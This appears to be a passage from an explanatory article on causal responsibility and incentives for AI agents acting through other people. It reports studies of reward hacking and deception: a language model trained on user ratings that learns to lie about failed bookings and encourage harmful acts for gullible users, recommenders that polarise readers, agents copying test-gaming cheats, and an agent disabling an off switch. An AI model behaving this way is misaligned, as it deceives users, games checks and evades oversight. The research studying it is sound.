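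Random assignment solves this problem for the total effect, but not for the effect with the customer's action held fixed. Suppose a company gives 100 random customers vague instructions and another 100 clear ones, and half of each group know their phones well. With vague instructions, 30 people try the fix, all of them experienced, and all succeed. With clear instructions, all 50 experienced customers try it and succeed, and 40 of the others try it too, but half of those 40 press the wrong switch. Among those who try, the success rate is 100% with vague instructions and 78% with clear ones. Clear instructions look harmful in this comparison only because they led less experienced customers to try.

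## How does another actor change reward hacking and penalties for side effects?

*Reward hacking* is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, and an agent that can influence other actors has more ways to do it. For example, a support agent rewarded for its total effect on customers can increase its reward by explaining things well or by misleading people. The opposite error is to hold an agent responsible for what other people did. Some designers penalise agents for changing their surroundings, to reduce accidental damage, but if the penalty also counts changes made by other people, the agent can learn to stop people from making them.

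### Making readers easier to predict

A program that recommends news articles and earns a reward for every click can raise its score by predicting more accurately what readers will like, or by changing readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. Such changes can be welcome, as when a system designed to prevent collisions by warning drivers makes collisions rarer. But a designer who rewards accurate predictions wants the program to learn readers' tastes without altering them, and the program gets the same score whichever it does.

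One apparent safeguard is to reward the program only for the click on the current article, so that it gains nothing by influencing the reader's later clicks. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a small game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
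| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that learns only from the current reward should therefore defect. Cooperation is the unwanted result in this test because it means the agent has learned to give up current reward to change its surroundings for later reward, like a recommender that changes readers to get more clicks later.

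Ordinary training nearly always produced agents that defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring. With large populations, agents often cooperated. Agents that had been cooperating for a while scored higher at ranking time, so the procedure copied them, although no single agent was learning from later rewards. Even without this selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It seldom switched moves, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −½.

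In a simulated news site, readers always grew more interested in the topics they saw, and satisfied readers came back more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit later from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the small game but failed on the news site.

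Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a program that learns from later rewards. It makes 30 recommendations to a simulated reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. They assumed that articles from the opposing side push readers further towards their own side, as some research on social media has found.

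A reader in this simulation might click on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Showing 30 left-wing articles would then get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles would annoy the reader enough to raise the 40% to 60%. Showing those eight first gets 0.8 clicks on average, and the remaining 22 left-wing articles get 13.2, for a total of 14. This order gets two more clicks even though the reader dislikes almost all of the first eight articles.

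A Q-learning program found this strategy. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing readers, it swapped the left-wing and right-wing articles. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because its recommendations could not polarise them. It also used the strategy on readers whose preferences it had not encountered in training.

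Kasirzadeh and Evans define this kind of exploitation by imagining the same training in a world where recommendations do not affect what readers like. If the program trained in that world would recommend something else in some situation, the actual program is exploiting its influence. This applies the but-for test to a learned policy instead of a single event, and it can detect manipulation even when each recommendation looks harmless.

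A much simpler program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most popular one. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that tampering was not needed for a high score. But about a third of that program's random choices came from the opposing side, so it also polarised readers a little. The experiment also cannot show how easily real readers change, because the designers built the effect into it.

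### Learning from users' approval

Chatbots have a more direct route to their reward, because users can rate them with a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The same model played the users, except that GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one type of conversation. After each batch of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model held the next batch.

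They used four kinds of conversation, each of which gives the model a different way to influence its rating:

- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see this and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions an error.
- A user in a therapy-like chat wants approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they do it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
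- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice to the undecided users. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, encourage drug use and theft, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. Its advice to the undecided users is the clearest case of an agent raising its score by changing what someone else does. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of the set-up is unrealistic because harmful choices seldom turn out so well.

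They then made the therapy conversations more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful replies. Even when 2% did so, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation, without needing a description of them as gullible. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This makes the behaviour hard to find. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from these users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

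Attempts to repair the training had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking task, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gives up on a trip doesn't ask about the ticket, so the failed booking no longer hurts the rating.

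The users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour. The general pattern still seems credible because it requires only that some users reward the wrong things and that the model can identify them.

### When the user is a language model

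Training with simulated users has since become a recognised way to build agents. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated customers that range from cooperative to vague and emotional. An agent trained this way can learn to influence the simulated user as well as to help it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so even the largest may start from a low level, but in all three settings deception rose by a larger percentage than approval.

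An agent can also exploit weaknesses in a simulated user that people may not share. In one task in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), the same small language model played the user and awarded the reward. Agents learned to write long answers that led it to mistakenly reveal information it was supposed to keep hidden or reward answers that did not meet its criteria. Because one model filled both roles, the agent's answers affected the simulated user and the judge at once.

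Taking the reward decision away from the simulated user may not fully solve this. *LOGIGEN* (2026) rewards an agent for bringing a database closer to a target state, so flattery alone earns nothing. But the simulated user still decides what to say next and when to end the conversation. If its behavior varies little, the agent might learn to exploit its habits instead of getting better at the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) guards against a similar problem by using different language models as judges in training and testing. This can expose an agent that has learned to exploit one judge, but not an agent that exploits a weakness all the judges share.

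### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also influence each other when none of them is being trained. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. They covered six commercial models, but most experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

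Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, its code recognised the faulty test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. This difference may overstate the teammates' influence. If agents cheat more on some problems, teams working on those problems will have more cheats in their records and more members who would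 have cheated anyway.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the record. The table shows how often three models cheated as the number of accepted cheats in the planted record increased.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

We can use these figures to estimate how many cheats depended on the teammate. If seeing a cheat never discourages an agent, 44 of every 96 cheats by gpt-5.6-luna, or 46%, would have happened even if it had not seen one. For gpt-4.1, the share is about 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

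A teammate's cheat might give an agent permission to cheat, or it might show the agent a method it had not thought of. Vaid found evidence for both. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Permission also seems to explain how cheating began in teams with an empty record, where 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated too, but only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it.

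The effect carried over to a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, the agent cheated on the second problem 70% of the time after an accepted cheat on the first, and 32% of the time after an empty record on the first. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the influence came from the conversation itself.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12% on the first problem, but they were far less useful once a cheat had been accepted. In a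 separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

Similar things happen outside planned experiments. A trick for fooling a proof checker spread through a library that stored every accepted proof, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. But it is hard to judge afterwards how strong such influence was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one case, agents were unlikely to find the others' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

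### Removing the reward for influence

Where training teaches an agent to steer people, designers can try to withhold the reward for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin by marking part of the world as *delicate*. This means that it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Someone's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the delicate part as it would be after that action. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

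U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The agent still gets credit for everything its action achieves by other routes, but the calculation treats the delicate part as if the agent had done the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. If the person's position is delicate, the new objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world without having a reason to cause them.

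They also tried the objective on the news site that Krueger and colleagues had simulated, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences drifted more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. But even random recommendations would have caused some drift, because readers always grew more interested in what they saw. Removing the incentive to influence the delicate part makes an agent safe only if that part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it.

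The main objection is that good guidance also works through people, so if everything a customer does counts as delicate, the agent again has no reason to explain things clearly. Choosing a better default does not help, because when instructions work only through the customer, the default changes every instruction's score by the same amount.

A designer could mark a smaller part of the person as delicate. In the booking task, that part might be the user's belief about whether the booking succeeded. The agent would then earn nothing by lying about the ticket, but it could still earn a reward by suggesting a later flight, because the suggestion works through the user's choice. Talking the user out of the trip also works through that choice, so the agent would again have a reason to do it. If the designer marks the choice as delicate too, the agent no longer earns a reward for the useful suggestion.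 The objective can separate honest from dishonest influence only when they take different routes to the reward.

Designers could reward good guidance directly, such as by having a checker grade each statement for truth and relevance. That reward would not depend on the customer. But Farquhar and colleagues intended their method for cases where such a reward is too hard to specify, and the screening experiments by Williams and colleagues show how an agent may find a form of influence that the checker misses.

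In the method's defence, Krueger and colleagues stress that removing an incentive to change people's minds is different from forbidding it. They do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A support agent trained in this way could still give instructions, perhaps because it first learned to imitate skilled human agents, but this part of its training would not improve those instructions. That limitation may be acceptable for a news recommender, but it is a serious drawback for an agent whose main job is to tell people what to do.

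The method also needs an estimate of Z(ā), the state the person would have been in after the default action. Beyond a single step, a designer generally cannot determine the path-specific effect from experiments without further assumptions, but can calculate it in a simulation. A simple substitute is to use a fixed model of the person's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a reader who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommendations would then keep getting recommendations based on an outdated profile.

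### Charging an agent for other people's changes

A path-specific objective ignores some of an agent's effects. A side-effect penalty does the opposite and charges the agent for changes that its task did not require, such as a broken vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

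r − β · d(state, baseline)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state is from a baseline state, and β sets how much this matters. With a suitable β, it is worth breaking eggs to make an omelette but not worth breaking a vase to save a few steps.

Their preferred measure, *relative reachability*, asks how many possible states the agent can no longer reach:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(state; x), 0)

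R(y; x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from y to x quickly, and 0 if it cannot get there. Breaking two vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one because it makes more states unreachable. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives every irreversible change the same maximum penalty.

The choice of baseline determines whose changes the agent pays for. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

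- the *starting state*, in which the agent found the world
- *inaction*, the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything
- *stepwise inaction*, the state it would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing

One test of the starting state as a baseline is set in a small sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. The agent can walk around the dish or knock it off the belt, and both routes take the same number of steps. Suppose the restaurant has 100 possible states, all reachable at the start, and the dish is uneaten in 60 of them. Once the customer has eaten, those 60 are out of reach, so d, the share of initially reachable states that have been lost, rises to 0.6. The agent is penalized for the customer's meal, which gives it a reason to knock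 the dish off the belt. Preventing a change that someone else is entitled to make is called *interference*.

The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing. But it causes another one when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second test, a vase moves towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With a penalty of 2 points per step, the agent loses 30 points if it leaves the vase intact for 15 more steps. The agent can collect its reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

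Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for lifting the vase only at the step when it does so. At the next step, the vase is already safely on the floor in the baseline, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change. Comparing only the two present states would miss the resulting breakage, because the vase is still whole when it touches the belt. The method therefore runs both states forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compares the outcomes.

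Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on these tests. The results for relative reachability, in the version that also counts the time needed to reach a state, were:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi off the belt | leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | lets the customer eat | puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | lets the customer eat | leaves the vase safe |

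Without any penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time and nearly always left the vase safe. The penalty meant to make the agent safer therefore caused both faults. A version of relative reachability that ignores time also avoided offsetting when used with the inaction baseline, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

The results come from tiny worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each test, they also chose the value of β that gave the best score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure for a real task could use it as the reward.

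The baseline also affects whether an agent accepts an override. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone. Under the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only lost possibilities led it to disable the switch, probably because staying on keeps more states within reach. Penalties that also counted gains did not have this effect, but they discourage useful changes.

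### When people respond to inaction

The sushi customer eats regardless of what the agent does. But many people would behave differently if an agent stopped working, and in those cases the inaction baselines depend on what those people would do.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with no other actor, in which an agent is driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. The crash would also spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggest a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define for every task.

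If the car also has a human driver who can take the wheel, the agent's penalty depends on whether that driver is alert. With an alert driver, doing nothing would lead to a smooth takeover and a clean seat, so the agent is penalized for spilling the coffee. If the driver is asleep, doing nothing would still lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill, even though it acted the same way. Its penalty is therefore lower when nobody else can prevent an accident, which is when we would most want it to be careful.

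The OR case causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder that a colleague would have deleted if the agent had been idle. The folder would have been lost either way, so a penalty that compares the outcome with inaction is zero. If the colleague's program uses the same penalty and would have left the folder alone while the agent acted, its penalty is also zero, because the agent deletes the folder regardless. Calculating the penalty separately for each actor may therefore penalize neither for a loss that either could have prevented.

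Designers could instead hold everyone else's actions fixed at what they actually were. The agent would then be penalized for the folder only if its own deletion made the difference given what the colleague did, and the sleeping driver would stay asleep in both comparisons. But this creates a loophole. Suppose a support agent is penalized for erasing data, but can end a call quickly by telling the customer to do a full reset. With the customer's actions held fixed, the data would have disappeared whatever the agent had written, so the agent receives no penalty for its advice.

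If the comparison lets the customer respond, the agent is penalized for the reset it recommended, for every setting a customer changes on its good advice, and perhaps for things the customer decides to do after an accurate answer. A large penalty would then teach it to say as little as possible. The designer faces the same choice as with rewards, but the risks are reversed, because leaving influence out of a penalty allows the agent to do harm through other people.

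Tests with simulated customers can hide these problems. In τ²-Bench, customers use their phones only when asked, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. An agent with a starting-state penalty would never see a customer change a setting unprompted, so it would have nothing to interfere with. Real customers restart their phones and delete things on their own, and the same agent might try to talk them out of doing so.

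## How is responsibility calculated when several choices combine?

An actor's causal responsibility for a failure is how much the failure depended on that actor's choices, regardless of the rewards or penalties used to train the actor. Computer scientists calculate it in several ways, which can give different answers even when everyone agrees on what happened.

### The two phone calls as equations

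A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations that determine their values. In the phone calls, let A be 1 if the agent takes its step and 0 if it does nothing. Likewise, C is 1 if the customer takes their step, and D is 1 if the data comes back.

- AND case: D = A × C
- OR case: D = max(A, C)

To work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, we set A to 0, leave the other equations alone and solve again. Researchers call this an *intervention*. If the customer reboots only when asked, we add the equation C = M, where M is 1 if the agent sends the request. Setting M to 0 then also sets C to 0. So we have to decide who influences whom before calculating anything.

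Halpern and Pearl use such models to define an *actual cause*, which is a cause of one particular event, as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking leading to cancer. Their definition has three main conditions. First, the action and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome would have been different without the action, if necessary with some other variables also set to suitable values. Third, the cause must include nothing unnecessary. Otherwise, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

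In the OR case, removing the agent's reset makes no difference unless we also set C to 0. The original definition allows this, so the reset and the reboot are each a cause. The stricter version that Halpern defends in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, so only the two steps together count as the cause.

The stricter version still gives a clear answer when the reset restores the data a minute before the customer reboots. With only A, C and D, this call looks the same as the OR case, so we add two variables. R is 1 if the reset cleared the fault, and B is 1 if the reboot did:

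- R = A
- B = C if R = 0, and otherwise 0
- D = max(R, B)

The reboot came too late, so B was 0. If we hold B at 0 and remove the reset, the data does not come back, which makes the reset a cause. Removing the reboot changes nothing no matter which variables we hold at their actual values, so the reboot is not a cause. This matches what most people would say, but only because we added the right variables.

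All of Halpern's definitions of causation agree on simple but-for causes. For the harder cases, he writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that equations alone are not enough, and added assumptions about what normally happens.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under these definitions, an action either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern instead assign each action a *degree of responsibility*. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. If the action is not a cause, its degree is 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the vote is 11 to 0, five other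 supporters must switch before a given supporter's vote decides the result, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

The table applies this rule to the phone calls, including calls in which neither party took its step.

| What happened | AND case | OR case |
|---|---|---|
| Both took their step and the data came back | 1 each | ½ each |
| Neither took its step and the data did not come back | ½ each | 1 each |

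The pattern reverses for failures because either party could have made a failed OR call succeed by acting alone. In a failed AND call, the agent's step would have helped only if the customer had also acted.

These degrees can add up to more than 1. They total 2 in a successful AND call and 6 in the close vote, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not act like probabilities at all. A degree of one half means that one other thing would have had to be different before the agent's choice mattered, not that the agent did half the work.

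The degree can also depend on which imagined situations we allow. In the call where the reset worked first, if we may imagine that the customer rebooted and the reboot failed, the outcome depends on the reset with no change to anything else that happened, so the agent's degree is 1. But if a reboot always clears this fault, that situation is impossible, and we have to imagine that the customer did not reboot. That is one change, so the agent's degree is ½. Chockler and Halpern give ½ for the equivalent case of two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

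### When later choices respond to earlier ones

Real tasks involve many steps, and what one actor does often depends on what another has done. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) therefore write a whole Dec-POMDP as a structural causal model. Each state, observation and action is a function of what came before and a noise variable that represents chance. To find out what would have happened if an actor had acted differently, they change the action, keep the noise the same and recalculate everything that follows, including the other actors' responses.

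They then show that existing definitions can go wrong if they ignore those responses. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Halpern's stricter definition lets us hold the assassin's choice fixed at the wine. An antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died.

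Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome and should not count as a cause. Their definition requires the set of imagined changes to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's choice is enough to save the victim, so there is no reason to change the bodyguard's as well. They also count an action as part of the cause only if the actor would have had the same information under the imagined changes. Otherwise, the action is only a background condition.

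When many actions are involved, Chockler and Halpern's rule for an actor's degree of responsibility becomes m/k, where k is the number of actions that must change to avoid the outcome, and m is the number of those that belong to the actor and form part of the cause. If several sets of changes would avoid the outcome, the actor gets the highest value of m/k.

Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so at the first. If he would not have tried again, changing that one action saves the victim, and his degree of responsibility is 1/1 = 1. But if his policy is to poison the water at the second chance whenever it is still clean, we have to change two actions to save the victim: the poisoning and the second attempt he would have made. Only the poisoning is part of the cause, so his degree falls to ½. Although he did the same thing in both cases, the more determined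 assassin is rated less responsible. An AI agent could lower its degree by adopting a policy of repeating any harmful action that fails.

Triantafyllou and colleagues close this loophole by leaving the actor's own background actions out of k, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also average over all the sets of changes that would have avoided the outcome, instead of using only the one with the highest value. The investigator must then decide how much weight to give each set, and that decision can change the answer. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 ways a team of two agents could have won a simulated card game that it drew 0–0. When they counted each distinct cause once, one agent bore most of the responsibility, but most of it shifted to the other agent as they took more detail into account.

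These calculations assumed that the investigator knows every actor's policy and the noise behind the recorded game. After a real accident, the investigator is unlikely to know either, especially if one of the actors is a person. Searching every combination of changes also takes too long except in small problems. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a faster search that starts with the most promising changes. They found that when too little about the noise can be inferred from the record, it may be impossible to estimate the degrees of responsibility well, even with unlimited computing power.

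### Dividing the blame for a poor result

Sometimes the question is not about one event but about a team that regularly does worse than it could. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare rules for dividing this loss, which they define as the best expected reward the team could have earned minus what it earns now. Two of the properties they look for are:

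- *validity*: the blame for all actors never adds up to more than the loss
- *performance monotonicity*: an actor that changes its policy so that the team does better, while the others carry on as before, never gets more blame for it

One of their proofs contains a small example that we can read as a repair job. An agent and its partner can each do nothing, apply a quick patch or carry out a full repair. A full repair earns 2. A patch gets in the way of a full repair, so if either applies one, they earn 0.9 whatever the other does. If both do nothing, they earn 0. Suppose the partner does nothing throughout.

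| Rule | Agent does nothing (loss 2): agent + partner | Agent applies a patch (loss 1.1): agent + partner |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| Shapley value | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| Average participation | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.73 + 0 = 0.73 |

The Shapley value averages what each actor adds over all orders of joining, which gives shares of blame that add up to the loss. When both actors do nothing, they share the blame equally because either could have earned the full 2 alone. Once the agent has applied a patch, nothing the partner does can improve the result, so the agent gets all the remaining blame. The patch raises the team's reward from 0 to 0.9, but it also raises the agent's blame from 1 to 1.1. This is a reasonable description of who could still have prevented the loss, but it creates a perverse incentive, because an agent that wanted to avoid blame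 would do nothing.

*Marginal contribution* is the amount by which an actor could have improved the result by changing only its own policy. It gives the agent the right incentive, since its blame falls from 2 to 1.1, but when both actors do nothing, their blame adds up to 4 for a loss of 2. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed *average participation* as a compromise. For every possible group of actors, it takes the loss that the group could have avoided, splits it equally among the members whose choices can matter, and averages the results. The agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73, but a third of the remaining loss is then assigned to no one.

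They also prove that some compromise is unavoidable. Any rule that divides the loss exactly, treats equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to actors who make no difference will sometimes assign an actor more blame for making better choices.

The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value but averages over all groups of the other actors instead of all orders of joining. With two actors the results are the same, but with three they can differ. Suppose three people review a software update that will cause a loss of 1. Any two objections would stop it, but nobody objects. One reviewer's objection makes the difference only if exactly one of the others objects too, which happens in two of the four possible groups of other reviewers. The index therefore assigns each reviewer a blame of ½, for a total of 1.5, which is more than the loss. The Shapley value assigns each of them a third. Marginal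 contribution assigns them nothing, because no single objection would have stopped the update.

In a simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules on a setup much like human oversight. One agent steered across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent could replace its move with a better one for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent got the least blame when that model was accurate. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it did not, so an overseer judged by either rule could reduce its blame by acting on an inaccurate model of the agent it oversees.

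These calculations assume that the investigator knows the actors' policies. When Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the Shapley value to estimated policies, it typically gave an actor too much blame. They also developed cautious versions of the rules that never give an actor more blame than it would get if its policy were fully known. These versions assign less blame in total, and the total shrinks as uncertainty about the policies grows.

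### A clinician, an AI and a patient

None of these rules shows how much of an action's effect came about through later choices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures this in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital before then.

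In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. That is the total effect of the override, which includes the effects of the resulting changes in the AI's later recommendations and the clinician's later decisions.

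Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate a mixed case to find out how much of the effect occurred through those later choices. In this case, the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but from then on the clinician and the AI make the choices they would have made after the override.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later choices | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they actually were | 0% |
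| Ventilation | As they would have been after the override | 37.4% |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after the override | 82% |

Changing only the later choices raises the chance of success from 0% to 37.4%. Changing the treatment as well raises it by another 44.6 points, to 82%. So 37.4/82 = 45.6% of the effect runs through the later choices of the clinician and the AI, and 44.6/82 = 54.4% runs through the patient's state. In the paper's terms, the formula is

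total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The *agent-specific effect* is the change from the first row to the second. The *reverse state-specific effect* is the change from the third row back to the second, −44.6 points, so subtracting it adds 44.6 points.

The two parts must add up to the total, because they are two steps from the first row to the third. We could also change the treatment first and keep the later choices as they were. The two parts would still add up to 82%, but the split could be different, because a better treatment may help more when the right choices follow it. The mixed case is also artificial, since the clinician and the AI would be responding to a patient who had received a different treatment. The 45.6% is therefore only one reasonable measure of the influence that ran through later choices.

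Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI, and attributed the larger part to the AI's responses. They also looked at 8,728 alternative actions in 600 failed treatments. Each action would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI, the less of an action's effect came through the clinician's later choices, and none did when the clinician never overrode the AI.

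The figure of 82% depends on an assumption that data cannot check. Suppose that half of all patients recover on drug X and half on drug Y, and that a patient has died on X. If the same patients recover on either drug, Y would not have saved this patient. If Y saves exactly those who would die on X, it would have. If recovery on one drug is unrelated to recovery on the other, the chance is 50%. All three possibilities would produce the same recovery rates, even in a perfect randomised trial, because nobody can test both drugs on the same patient.

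Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among such explanations by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Roughly, this means that good luck with one action would also have been good luck with another, so in the drug example the patient would have died on Y too. They note that this assumption is compatible with any set of transition probabilities. Observed frequencies therefore cannot show it to be false. An engineer can sometimes restore a software agent's earlier situation and rerun it with a different action, but nobody can do this with a patient.

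### How much does a supervisor contribute?

The clinician who never overrides the AI is an extreme case of a common arrangement, in which a machine recommends and a person has the final say. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much the person in this arrangement contributes on average. They object that degrees of responsibility describe one known set of past actions, whereas designers need to know how much a person will contribute over many future decisions.

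Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Z whose possible values have probabilities p, it is H(Z) = −Σ p · log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The human's share of responsibility is

H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

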